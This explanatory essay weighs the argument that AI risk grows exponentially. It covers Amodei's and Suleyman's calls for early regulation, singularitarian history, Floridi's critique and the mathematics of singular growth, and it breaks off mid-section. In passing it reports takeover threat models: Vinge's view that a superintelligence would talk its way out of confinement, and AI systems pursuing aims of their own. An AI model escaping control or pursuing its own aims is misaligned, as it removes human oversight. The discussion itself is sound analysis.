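# Do the risks of advanced AI grow exponentially? The arguments, the singularitarian view, and the case for regulating ahead

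## The argument from exponential growth, stated in full

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly since about 2010, and some researchers, company heads and political writers expect its capacity for harm to grow in the same way. The exponential-risk view is that AI's capability and potential for harm grow exponentially, so lawmakers who wait to see the harm before writing rules will be very late. The view rests on claims about growth, spread, danger and the speed of government, each of which has critics. It does not depend on a technological singularity, a supposed future event at which machine intelligence outruns human understanding and control.

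### Exponential growth, compute and the frontier

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by a constant percentage per unit of time. It then doubles at a fixed interval, called its doubling time. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 32 after five years and 1,024 after ten, whereas one that starts at 1 and gains 1 each year reaches only 11 after ten. In general, a quantity that starts at x₀ and has a doubling time T is x₀ × 2^(t/T) after time t.

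Now suppose the quantity becomes dangerous at 1,000. After seven years it is 128, about an eighth of the dangerous level, and someone who looked only at its current size would see little cause for alarm. Three years later it has passed 1,000. But exponential growth can also be slow. Savings that earn 2% a year grow exponentially, and they take about 35 years to double. Anyone forecasting danger therefore has to specify what is doubling, how quickly, and for how long.

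The best-documented case of exponential growth in AI is compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a computer adding or multiplying two numbers (AXRP podcast, *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, 2024). In *The Exponential Compute Ramp* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now works on AI at Microsoft, imagines a room full of people with calculators, where each press of the equals key is one operation. Compute grows when more people join the room, when they type faster, or when they spend less time waiting for the next number. By his figures, training a leading model took about 10^14 operations in 2010 and over 10^26 in 2025, a trillionfold rise, or about forty doublings in fifteen years.

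The research group Epoch AI tracks the same quantity for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the compute behind frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months.

In debates about where this growth leads, "takeoff" means the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. A rapid takeoff lasts months or less, while a slower one would leave governments some time to react.

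### Two statements of the view

The clearest recent statement of the argument is *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Amodei starts from the claim that AI advances faster than governments legislate. Four years earlier, he writes, AI models could hardly produce one coherent line of code. They now write most of the code at the major AI companies, and they have made similar gains in fields such as biology, physics and law. These gains follow the "scaling laws", regularities that link a model's performance to the compute that goes into it, which by his account have more than a decade of evidence behind them. If they hold for another year or two, Amodei expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a model that surpasses Nobel laureates in most fields, working in parallel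 and faster than people do. The US Congress can take several years to pass a law, and Amodei thinks that AI could develop from "an amusing toy" into the country of geniuses in that time.

Amodei also explains why the rules are late. In 2023 and 2024, people who followed the trend expected AI to change policy as much as nuclear weapons had changed geopolitics, while people who looked at the products of the day saw something closer to a new consumer app. Nobody knew what form the risks would take, and a law based on a wrong guess would have burdened companies without making anyone safer. Anthropic therefore supported little more than disclosure rules and other modest measures. Amodei thinks this period ended in the months before the essay, when Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview showed that frontier models endanger the computer systems that finance and critical infrastructure depend on.

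Amodei now wants binding rules, including mandatory testing, for the dangers he sees emerging. But he declines to propose laws for a later stage at which AI might resemble weaponizable nuclear material, saying, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves." He supports anticipatory regulation, meaning rules or public capacities that a government puts in place before the harms they address have occurred, but more cautiously than his talk of exponentials might suggest.

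He is also an interested party. Anthropic released two policy frameworks with the essay, one for frontier AI and one for job losses, and The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported that the company is prepared to back them with significant funding. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists a government power to block dangerous deployments among the proposals' aims. That power would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals, but the company sells frontier models and gains when customers and investors believe that the growth will continue. Costly entry requirements can also protect firms that are already in a market. Amodei may still be right, but his account of the trend needs checking against evidence from people who do not sell frontier models.

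The political scientist Ian Bremmer and Suleyman, who then led the AI developer Inflection AI, had already made much the same case before the essay, in *The AI Power Paradox* (August 2023). They reported that the compute behind the most powerful models had grown tenfold every year for ten years, and that abilities which are expensive at the frontier soon become cheap. Three years after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3, open-source teams had matched it with models less than one-sixtieth of its size. Meanwhile, European governments had taken a decade or more to regulate social media, and the United States had still not finished. Bremmer and Suleyman concluded that governance must prevent the gravest harms before they occur, and that developers should have to show that their systems are safe.

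Their estimate of tenfold annual growth and Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold cover different years and different sets of models, so they need not conflict. But a modest difference in the annual rate makes a large difference to a long-range forecast. Over ten years, tenfold annual growth multiplies a quantity by ten billion, while fivefold growth multiplies it by about ten million, roughly a thousand times less.

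The two essays also differ over what kind of harm continued growth in capability would lead to. Bremmer and Suleyman argued that a single malign AI model could do damage everywhere, unlike cars or aeroplanes, whose worst failures are individual accidents. Three years later, Amodei takes cars, aeroplanes and drugs as the best comparison for AI at its present stage. We can't tell from a growth curve for capability which comparison is right.

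### The premises

The reasoning that the two essays share comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. AI capability grows exponentially.
2. The growth will last long enough to matter, and it may speed up.
3. Capability reaches the world quickly.
4. Risk rises with capability.
5. Institutions adapt more slowly than AI improves.
6. So lawmakers must prepare rules ahead of the harm.

**Capability grows exponentially.** Compute grows exponentially because companies buy more and better chips each year, and capability grows with compute, as the scaling laws describe. Together, these trends produce exponential growth in capability only if the relation between compute and capability preserves the shape of the curve, and on some measures it does not. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview of early 2026, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said that scores on mathematics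 contests rise log-linearly with the length of training. Each doubling of the training adds about the same number of points, so exponential growth in training produces a straight line in the scores. Epoch AI's index of model capability has also followed a straight line. It has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models that work through a problem step by step before they answer). The same progress can follow a different curve on a different measure, so the argument depends heavily on whether the chosen measure tracks something that matters for risk.

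**The growth lasts, and may speed up.** No exponential trend in the physical world continues forever, but the argument only needs this one to continue until AI reaches a dangerous level. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years "if the exponential continues", which he called uncertain. He told Patel there is a 90% chance that the "country of geniuses" will arrive within ten years.

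AI progress could speed up through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Amodei wrote in January that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and so speeding up work on the next generation of models. He thought one generation might build the next on its own within one to two years.

Suleyman expects a further thousandfold rise in effective compute by the end of 2028. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more calculation, and he cites research suggesting that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months. If that rate and Epoch AI's figure of fivefold annual growth in compute both held from April 2026, when he wrote, effective compute would grow slightly more than a thousandfold. His forecast therefore extrapolates existing trends and assumes no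 new acceleration.

The trends may not hold. Epoch AI points out that the leading companies have expanded faster than the world's total stock of AI compute because they started with a limited share of it. Once they hold most of that stock, their growth will depend on how fast the world can produce more chips and data centres. According to a summary by the law firm Wiggin, the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert assessment, leaves open whether progress will slow because of bottlenecks in data or energy, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research.

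**Capability reaches the world quickly.** It can spread by copying. Bremmer and Suleyman stressed that software is far easier to share or steal than a physical weapon, and gave the example of Llama-1, a Meta model that leaked onto the internet within days of its debut in 2023. Capability can also spread by diffusion, as firms, institutions and people in daily life start using a technology. Amodei told Patel that he sees "one fast exponential" in what models can do and another, downstream of it, in their adoption. His evidence was Anthropic's revenue, which rose about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. He granted that such growth must slow, and that large firms adopt new tools months later than start-ups do because of legal and security checks.

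The two processes matter for different harms. Slow adoption could delay mass unemployment, because that requires thousands of firms to reorganise their work. It might do little to delay an attack, because a criminal needs only a single copy of a model.

**Risk rises with capability.** Bremmer and Suleyman argued that AI is dual-use. The systems that drive cars can also drive tanks, and a program that diagnoses diseases might help to design one. They wrote that the damage AI might do "has no obvious cap". Amodei's January essay grouped the dangers by cause. AI systems might pursue aims of their own, terrorists might use them for destruction, and a state or company might use them to seize power. Even a peaceful "country of geniuses" could put masses of people out of work, or destabilise societies through the speed of change.

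On a strong reading of the premise, expected harm itself doubles at regular intervals. On a weaker reading, harm becomes possible at certain levels of capability, and fast growth means AI reaches those levels in quick succession. Neither essay gives a doubling time for harm, and the weaker reading is enough to support the argument's conclusion.

**Institutions adapt more slowly.** If a law takes time L to draft and pass, and the relevant quantity doubles every T, that quantity is 2^(L/T) times larger when the law passes than when drafting began. With a doubling time of one year and a delay of three years, the factor is eight. At Epoch AI's rate for training compute, the factor over the same three years is 125.

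Concern about this gap extends beyond the people who run AI companies. In a statement carried by AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the safety report, called the gap between the pace of the technology and the ability to put safeguards in place "a critical challenge". The safety report also describes an "evidence dilemma". As Wiggin summarises it, the technology advances rapidly while evidence about new risks and ways to reduce them emerges slowly.

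**So lawmakers must prepare rules before the harm occurs.** The five premises are forecasts, but this conclusion is a recommendation, so it also requires the judgement that acting too late can be expected to do more harm than acting on thin evidence. Someone could accept every forecast and still think early rules would address the wrong problems. Amodei himself took roughly that position on binding safety rules in 2024.

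### Who accepts which premises

Singularitarians expect a technological singularity and hold that people should act now to shape it. They accept all five premises, including the most extreme form of the premise about lasting growth, in which machine intelligence recursively improves itself until humans can no longer control it. They conclude that institutions must prepare before that point because none could catch up afterward.

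People who hold the exponential-risk view accept the same premises without expecting such an event. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei rejected the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days, because building hardware and running biological experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. He also rejected the opposite idea, that smarter-than-human AI would add very little.

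Sceptics of rapid change deny at least one of the first four premises. Some expect capability growth to flatten. Others accept the growth but regard AI as a normal technology, whose effects will take decades to spread through the economy and leave institutions time to adjust.

History gives the sceptics some support. Masoud Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, reviews upheavals from the invention of writing to nuclear weapons and the internet, and finds that none was a strict singularity and that societies eventually absorbed each of them through new norms and institutions. Several of these adjustments took decades or longer, however, which may be too slow if the relevant doubling time is a matter of months. Makrehchi thinks that AI will be governable in its typical effects but could still be singular in its rare worst cases. His proposed tests for telling the two paths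 apart as events unfold include whether simple scaling models continue to predict performance, and whether labour markets, schools and the law adapt to AI within years or are overwhelmed within months.

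## What singularitarians believe, and who rejects it

Singularitarian belief developed in four texts published between 1965 and 2001. All four predict that machines or enhanced humans will surpass present human intelligence and transform human life, but they differ on how sudden the change will be and what people should do about it.

### The founding texts

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

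Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. He expected it to be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also thought human survival depended on building it early. His argument has a gap, because even if a machine can design a slightly better one, the next improvement may be harder. The philosopher David Thorstad has since built a critique on this point.

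The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge called the event a singularity in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction lists his 1983 use of the word in the magazine *Omni* as the earliest known example in this sense. John von Neumann had spoken of an approaching "singularity" in the 1950s, but Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress that kept accelerating. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, and thought it might come from AI, from computer networks that "wake up", from close links between people and computers, or from biology. He based his timing largely on the steady improvement of hardware, and wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

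Vinge expected a superhuman intelligence to create a still greater one in less time, and so on, in "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". The human era might end within months or even days of the first such machine. He thought nobody could prevent this, because automation gives such an advantage in business and war that a country which banned it would only ensure that someone else got there first. He didn't expect confinement to work either, since a machine that thinks a million times faster than its keepers would eventually talk its way out. People could still set the initial conditions, he wrote, but as with starting an avalanche, they might not know which push was right.

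The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, based his forecast on a general theory of growth. He argued that each stage of evolution or technology produces tools that speed up the next, and that success attracts money, which speeds up progress further. Growth is then super-exponential, meaning that its percentage rate keeps rising. As evidence, he plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, using 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

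Kurzweil also believed that the pace of technical progress as a whole was doubling every decade. A century of such doubling would contain about 14,800 years of progress at the starting pace. Kurzweil thought the doubling would speed up, and he put the figure for the twenty-first century at about 20,000 years. His evidence for this is much weaker than his data on computers. There is no agreed unit of technical progress, and he inferred its pace from the gaps between milestones he chose, from fire and the wheel to the World Wide Web.

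Yet Kurzweil conceded that his curve contains no mathematical singularity, because growth remains finite at every date. A mathematical singularity is a point in time at which a modelled quantity becomes infinite. The change would look like a rupture only to people whose minds had stayed as they are now. He expected most people to merge with their machines, so that the resulting civilisation would still be human. According to Fortune (2026), his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* predicted human-level AI around 2029 and the merger around 2045.

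### How the word changed its meaning

Mark Plus, a member of the Extropian movement of technological optimists, coined "singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who believes in the concept of a singularity. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky later wanted to build a movement around the idea. By his own account, quoted in an Alignment Forum entry, he asked Plus for ownership of the word and received it.

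*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) then redefined a singularitarian as someone who thinks that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and who works to bring it about. Thinking a singularity possible or probable was no longer enough. A singularitarian must also regard the singularity as a natural, non-mystical event that people bring about through technology, and must be willing to share the fate of the rest of humanity. The last condition excludes anyone who hopes to become the first uploaded mind and leave everyone else behind.

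Yudkowsky hoped for endless growth for everyone, but he accepted that a superintelligence might have no particular reason to be fond of people and might break them up for "spare atoms". He had once been sure that a superintelligent machine would also be supremely ethical. Soon after he co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, he turned from hastening the singularity to making AI friendly. "Singularitarian" thus came to mean someone who works for a good singularity.

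The word's meaning has since broadened again. LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*, an entry on a forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing, notes that some people apply the term to anyone who predicts a singularity. It adds that Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps jokingly, that the original activists call themselves "Elder Singularitarians". A few people still call themselves singularitarians. Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance* mentions that its writer has the word on his business card.

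### Five claims under one name

The doctrine contains at least five claims: a transforming event will come, it is fairly near, it will bring superintelligence, it will decide humanity's fate, and the main duty of people alive now is to steer it. Supporters and critics both tend to treat these as a single belief, but a person can accept some and reject others. Von Neumann spoke of a singularity without superhuman minds, and Yudkowsky let people into his movement who expected only a drastic acceleration of technology. Kurzweil predicted superintelligence but did not expect it to push humanity aside.

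The claim that the event is near has the poorest record so far. Good's deadline passed a quarter of a century ago, though Vinge's window runs until 2030. Even if a singularity is coming soon and will decide everything, people have a duty to steer it only if steering can work, and that duty is their main one only if no other problem deserves the effort more.

Yudkowsky thought these differences should matter little in practice. He wrote that someone who expected only rapid economic growth and an end to hunger should divide their efforts in about the same way as someone who expected humans to become gods. That may be true for an activist who wants the event to happen under either description, but whether the change will take decades or a weekend matters a great deal to a lawmaker, because a law takes years to pass.

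### Floridi's objections

In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015), the philosopher Luciano Floridi described the debate over thinking machines as a quarrel between two churches. He attributed three dogmas to singularitarians: artificial superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, there is a major risk that it will dominate humanity, and the present generation has a primary responsibility to prevent it or make it benign.

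Floridi and Yudkowsky use "singularitarian" for different groups. Floridi included Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk because they had warned about AI, whereas Yudkowsky's definition covers people who want superintelligence and work towards it. Kurzweil belongs in most lists of singularitarians but hardly accepts Floridi's dogma about domination.

Floridi mainly objects that singularitarians treat a mere logical possibility as a real prospect. "I could be sick tomorrow" deserves attention if the speaker already feels unwell. "I could be a butterfly that dreams of being human" is also logically possible, but nobody plans for it. He also called the doctrine "irresponsibly distracting", a worry for people in rich societies who forget about poverty, violence and environmental disasters.

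Simeone (2022), in *Unknown Future, Repeated Present*, compared Floridi with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the danger widely known. She says Floridi asks whether superintelligence is plausible, while Bostrom thinks its mere possibility justifies planning for it. This understates Bostrom's case, because Simeone also reports that he thinks human-level AI may arrive this century and sees no sign of the field slowing down. He and Floridi therefore disagree about the evidence as well as how much of it is needed to justify planning.

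Floridi also called singularitarianism irrefutable, like all views based on faith, which is unfair to the founding texts. Good made a dated forecast, which failed. Vinge gave a range of dates and said he expected that, if he were wrong, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design of ever more complex machines, and nothing would ever "wake up".

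Floridi borrowed a joke from *The Economist*, which calculated that if farmed turkeys kept growing at their recent rate, they would dwarf the planet within 6,000 years. Growth that looks exponential at first may follow an S-curve and level off at a ceiling. This is a good reply to anyone who simply extends a trend, but Kurzweil had already built S-curves into his theory. He expected each method of computing to reach its limits and a new one to replace it, as transistors had replaced vacuum tubes, and he predicted that transistors would stop shrinking by 2019. Even if AI's growth does follow an S-curve, the ceiling could be above or below human ability.

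Floridi calls the singularitarians' opponents "AItheists". They argue that AI is only computers, that computers only manipulate symbols, and that this cannot produce thought, so there is nothing to discuss or fear. Floridi agrees that the machines do not think, but he rejects the conclusion. A computer can help land an aircraft or predict what people will buy without understanding either task, and people can misuse such machines on a vast scale. The "H.A.L." in his title stands for "Humanity At Large".

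### Does zero intelligence stay at zero?

In *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, Floridi (2022) replied to people who think that machines are slowly becoming more intelligent and must eventually get there. He wrote that present and foreseeable machines have the intelligence of an abacus, which is zero, and that adding zeros always gives zero. In the formula for exponential growth, x₀ × 2^(t/T), this amounts to setting the starting value x₀ to zero, so the result stays zero after any number of doublings.

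The arithmetic is correct, so the reply depends on what the zero measures. In his newspaper article *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, Floridi wrote that a computer lacks understanding, consciousness, intuitions, and anything else that people would recognise as a mental life. If intelligence means having a mental life, the achievements of AI systems in 2026 do not refute him, because success at a task does not prove that a system has a mental life.

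But Good defined ultraintelligence by performance, and by that measure the starting value is above zero. AI models now write most of the code at the major AI companies, by Amodei's account, and some of that code helps build the next generation of models. Good based his argument for an intelligence explosion on this same activity, machines designing machines.

Floridi's own theory makes his reply harder to defend. He holds that AI has "divorced" agency from intelligence, so that machines can perform more and more tasks, including some beyond human ability, without intelligence. If AI research is one of these tasks, a machine without a mental life could do it, and Good's loop could run without any understanding. To rebut this, Floridi would have to show that designing better AI requires real understanding in a way that landing an aircraft does not. AI can also be dangerous without understanding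 what it does, for example if it can break into a bank's computers.

Floridi has a better argument, which he credits to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Climbing a tree is not a first step towards the moon, because the climb ends at the top. Present methods of building AI may likewise work well up to a point and go no further. This is a claim about the methods, so evidence can count for or against it.

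Floridi's record as a forecaster is mixed. In 2015 he offered to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal in the Loebner Prize, a contest based on Turing's test of machine conversation, before July 2018. No program did. But in 2022 he gave the language model GPT-3 as an example of machines that "keep being just machines", and later models of the same broad design, with more compute and better training, learned to write working software. This kind of model had much more room to improve than his article suggested, though that does not prove it can lead to superintelligence.

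### From hardware to intelligence

A reply to Floridi in The Next Web (2016) predicted that machines would continue to gain intelligence "with the doubling of processing power every 18 months". Dubhashi and Lappin (2017), in *AI Dangers*, disputed this inference. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes hardware and gives no reason to expect AI to improve at the same rate. They thought AI had progressed in irregular and often unexpected spurts. The successes of the time were in narrow tasks, such as image recognition, and depended mostly on large sets of examples that people had labelled. None of the systems improved themselves in the way Good imagined.

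Dubhashi and Lappin were right that growth in an input proves nothing about an output until someone has measured how the two are related. Researchers have since measured this relationship for language models, producing the scaling laws that Amodei relies on, but these laws do not imply that performance doubles whenever compute does. The other objections are now dated, because today's language models learn largely from unlabelled text, handle a wide range of tasks, and write software that goes into their successors.

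### Those who reject the event

Dubhashi and Lappin rejected both the singularity and the alarm about superintelligence. They judged the chance of a singularity in the foreseeable future "exceedingly small". They also thought AI was too immature for anyone to assess such a risk credibly, whereas the science of climate change and gene editing was good enough to plan a response. But they called the social problems posed by automation a major crisis of public policy, citing reports that it might eliminate up to half the jobs in countries such as the United States and Sweden within a few decades. They wrote that governments had no plausible programmes for dealing with the upheaval.

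Doubt that superintelligence is near can be a reason for more caution. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) responds to people who would worsen climate change in the short term to build a superintelligence that might later solve it. It concludes that we have too little reason to think such a system is close enough to justify taking substantial risks to develop it.

Other writers accept exponential growth but reject or set aside the idea of a singularity. Amodei rejects the idea of a transformation within seconds or days. In his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman dismissed the debate over whether and when a singularity will arrive as a red herring that leads people to overlook the nearer milestones AI keeps passing. He wanted people to focus on what increasingly capable systems could do along the way and who would contain them.

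Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is harder to place because he uses the word "singularity" but describes a much less dramatic change. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, and no light escapes from inside it. Singularitarians had used the term for the point past which nobody can foresee the future. Yet Altman found life past that point "much less weird than it seems like it should be", and he forecast what would come next. He described progress as one smooth exponential curve, which looks vertical to people looking forward and flat to people looking back.

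In *Past the event horizon?*, Kahn (2025) took Altman to mean that AI had begun to improve itself, and reported a heated argument about the claim on social media. A year later, Fortune reported that Altman was already thinking about what comes after superintelligence, and that his comments and Musk's had brought new attention to the singularity. Altman, like Amodei, sells the technology he makes forecasts about. Floridi had warned in 2015 that people with financial reasons to say yes are the last ones we should ask whether thinking machines are possible. The idea of a gentle singularity also suits AI companies, because it promises enormous change without suggesting that anyone should stop.

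Altman's smooth curve is close to Kurzweil's, which also had no break. Someone can accept this kind of singularity without believing much more about growth than Amodei or Suleyman does. The sharper disagreement is with Vinge, who expected a moment after which human decisions would no longer count. Human decisions could still stop counting on a smooth curve, because people can lose control of a process gradually.

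## Exponential, faster than exponential, and singular growth

Vinge's runaway and Altman's smooth curve are different shapes of growth, and a single equation can produce both. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from it because economists often use it to model feedback. Let A be the capability of AI systems on some scale, and let dA/dt be the speed at which A rises. Then

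dA/dt = kA^r

The constant k sets the overall speed of growth. The exponent r describes how much existing capability helps to produce more. If r is 0, existing capability doesn't help, and A rises by the same amount every year. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed of growth, and if r is 2, doubling A quadruples it. The table shows the results when A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year.

| r | A after t years | A after ten years | Time each doubling takes |
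|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | √(1 + 2t) | 4.6 | four times as long as the one before |
| 0 | 1 + t | 11 | twice as long |
| ½ | (1 + t/2)² | 36 | 1.4 times as long |
| 1 | e^t | about 22,000 | the same |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | infinite after one year | half as long |

When r is 2, the first doubling takes six months, the next three months, the next six weeks, and so on. These times add up to one year, so A passes every finite value before the year is over, and the equation has a mathematical singularity at that date. The same happens for every r above 1. A formula in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), puts the singularity after ten years in the table's units for an exponent of 1.1, and after a hundred for an exponent of 1.01. Whether r is above 1 for AI research depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

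### Ceilings

The logistic equation, dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K), is the usual model of how exponential growth ends. K is a ceiling. While A is a tiny fraction of K, 1 − A/K is almost 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential. The percentage growth rate falls as A rises, towards zero as A approaches K. The result is an S-curve with its inflection point, where A rises fastest in absolute terms, at half the ceiling.

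Suppose three quantities start at 1 and at first double every year. The first has no ceiling, the second has a ceiling of a million, and the third has a ceiling of 1,000. After five years they stand at 32, 32 and 31, so a measurement with an error of 3% could not distinguish them. After ten years they stand at 1,024, 1,023 and 506. The third has just reached its turning point, and the second won't reach its own for another ten years.

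The data that would reveal a ceiling therefore arrive late. S-curves often fit past data very well, but according to *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) they tend to predict the future poorly unless the data run from before the turning point to after it. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports that early and middle data alone leave an extremely wide range of plausible ceilings. Growth can also slow in ways the logistic equation doesn't describe. A LessWrong post, *why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, gives the example of a brake that has no effect until it suddenly comes on, so early data would contain no trace of it.

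Predicting when exponential growth will end would be hard even with better data. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a model of Spain's first COVID-19 wave to official figures up to 29 March 2020. The model matched the past well, but gave a 26% chance that the lockdown would make infections peak and a 74% chance that it would only slow their growth. The peak came around 18 April, after the government had tightened the lockdown on 30 March. When Castro and colleagues replaced the official figures with perfect simulated data, the forecasts still diverged widely. They also warned that a bend in the curve does not prove that growth is about to end, because growth may be settling into a slower exponential.

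Sceptics are therefore right that every exponential becomes an S-curve, but this doesn't tell us when. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of official forecasters who kept predicting that the growth of solar power was about to level off, while it continued at the same rate. It suggests that someone who knows nothing else about a trend should expect it to last about as long again as it already has. If rapid AI progress began in 2019, this rule gives it an even chance of lasting another seven years and a 22% chance of ending within two. But forecasters know other things about AI, such as how fast companies can build data centres, and some think they already see signs of a slowdown. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), for example, fits an S-curve to the length of the tasks that AI models can complete.

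### The same beginning, a different end

Data that look exponential are also consistent with singular growth. Changing the minus sign in the logistic equation to a plus gives dA/dt = kA(1 + A/K). The curve again starts out almost exactly exponential, but the growth rate rises as A approaches K, and A becomes infinite at a finite date.

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, derived this equation by assuming that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers by a fixed factor. If people add to knowledge at a steady pace, computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers also add to knowledge, in proportion to their speed, growth eventually becomes singular. Their contribution is too small to notice at first, and about seven doubling times before the singularity, computer speed is still within 1% of an ordinary exponential.

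Moravec thought his assumption about knowledge was "surely too optimistic", because a new discovery often makes an older one obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. He tried weaker versions of the assumption and found that most of them still led to a singularity.

World population followed a curve of this kind for centuries. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. In their equation, the population reached infinity in late 2026, give or take five and a half years, and they put Friday, 13 November 2026 in the title. They chose the day as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday, and Time magazine reported that he did not believe in a literal infinity, but the fit was serious. They calculated that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years using the evidence of his day.

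In 2023, three years before the predicted date, a little over eight billion people were alive. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, found that population followed a hyperbola with a singularity in 2030 from about 1700 to 2000, then fell below it. The equation described three centuries of accelerating growth fairly well but did not predict how that growth would end. Ord likewise doubts that anyone working on models of AI expects a real quantity to become infinite. If a model has a singularity, factors outside the model must make growth depart from it before that date.

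### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

The equation dA/dt = kA^r seems to allow almost nothing between exponential growth and a singularity. If r is even slightly above 1, A becomes infinite in a finite time. Anyone who expects AI's growth rate to keep rising would then have to expect growth toward a singularity, at least until the model broke down.

Ord shows that this dilemma comes from the choice of equation. He lets the speed of progress be any function of capability, f(A). At that speed, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives

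t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

A becomes infinite, at time t*, if and only if the total is finite. Ord calls a finite total the blow-up condition. He also requires f(A) to stay above zero throughout, since otherwise growth would stall.

If f(A) = A, every doubling of A takes the same time, so infinitely many doublings would take forever. If f(A) = A², each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many take only a finite time. If f(A) = A log A, using the natural logarithm, and A starts at 2, the first four doublings take 0.69, 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22 units of time. The doubling times keep shrinking toward zero, so A eventually outgrows every exponential. But they shrink so slowly that their total grows without limit, reaching 6.9 units after a thousand doublings and 13.8 after a million.

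The solution of this equation is A₀^(e^t), a double exponential, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. Starting from 2, A passes a million within three units of time and is about 27 quadrillion after four. If the logarithm is raised to any power above 1, the solution again has a singularity, with A becoming infinite in a finite time.

Ord thinks a population of A AI researchers could make progress at a rate proportional to A log A if each one's contribution grew with the logarithm of A, perhaps because they learned a little from one another's work. He admits that these conditions are narrow and could easily fail if ideas became even slightly harder to find.

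Kurzweil had favoured the same equation. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, which Ord quotes, he found it more plausible than one with a power above 1 because it avoids "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". He thought the long record of computing already showed double exponential growth.

Kurzweil still wanted a link with the mathematical term. In the epilogue to *The Singularity Is Near*, he wrote that if future civilisations could create and colonise other universes, their intelligence could eventually exceed any finite level, just as a function does at a singularity. But an exponential also exceeds any finite level eventually, and so does a rising straight line. A singularity differs because the quantity passes every finite level before a fixed date.

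### Generation time

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, as though each slightly better AI immediately started work on the next. In practice, people or AI systems have to design, train and test a new model before it can contribute. Ord calls the time one round of improvement takes the "generation time". It might be decades for a new way of making chips, months for a better training method, and seconds for an AI agent that rewrites the software around it.

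The mathematics changes a great deal if growth happens in rounds rather than continuously. The continuous equation dA/dt = A², starting from 1, reaches infinity after one year. If A² is instead the amount added in each year-long round, A is only 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, 3,263,442. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

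A singularity is still possible if the rounds get shorter. Let Tₙ be the length of round n and ΔAₙ the gain it brings. Ord's Singularity Theorem states that A becomes infinite at a finite date if, and only if, both of these hold:

- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
- The gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to more than any finite number.

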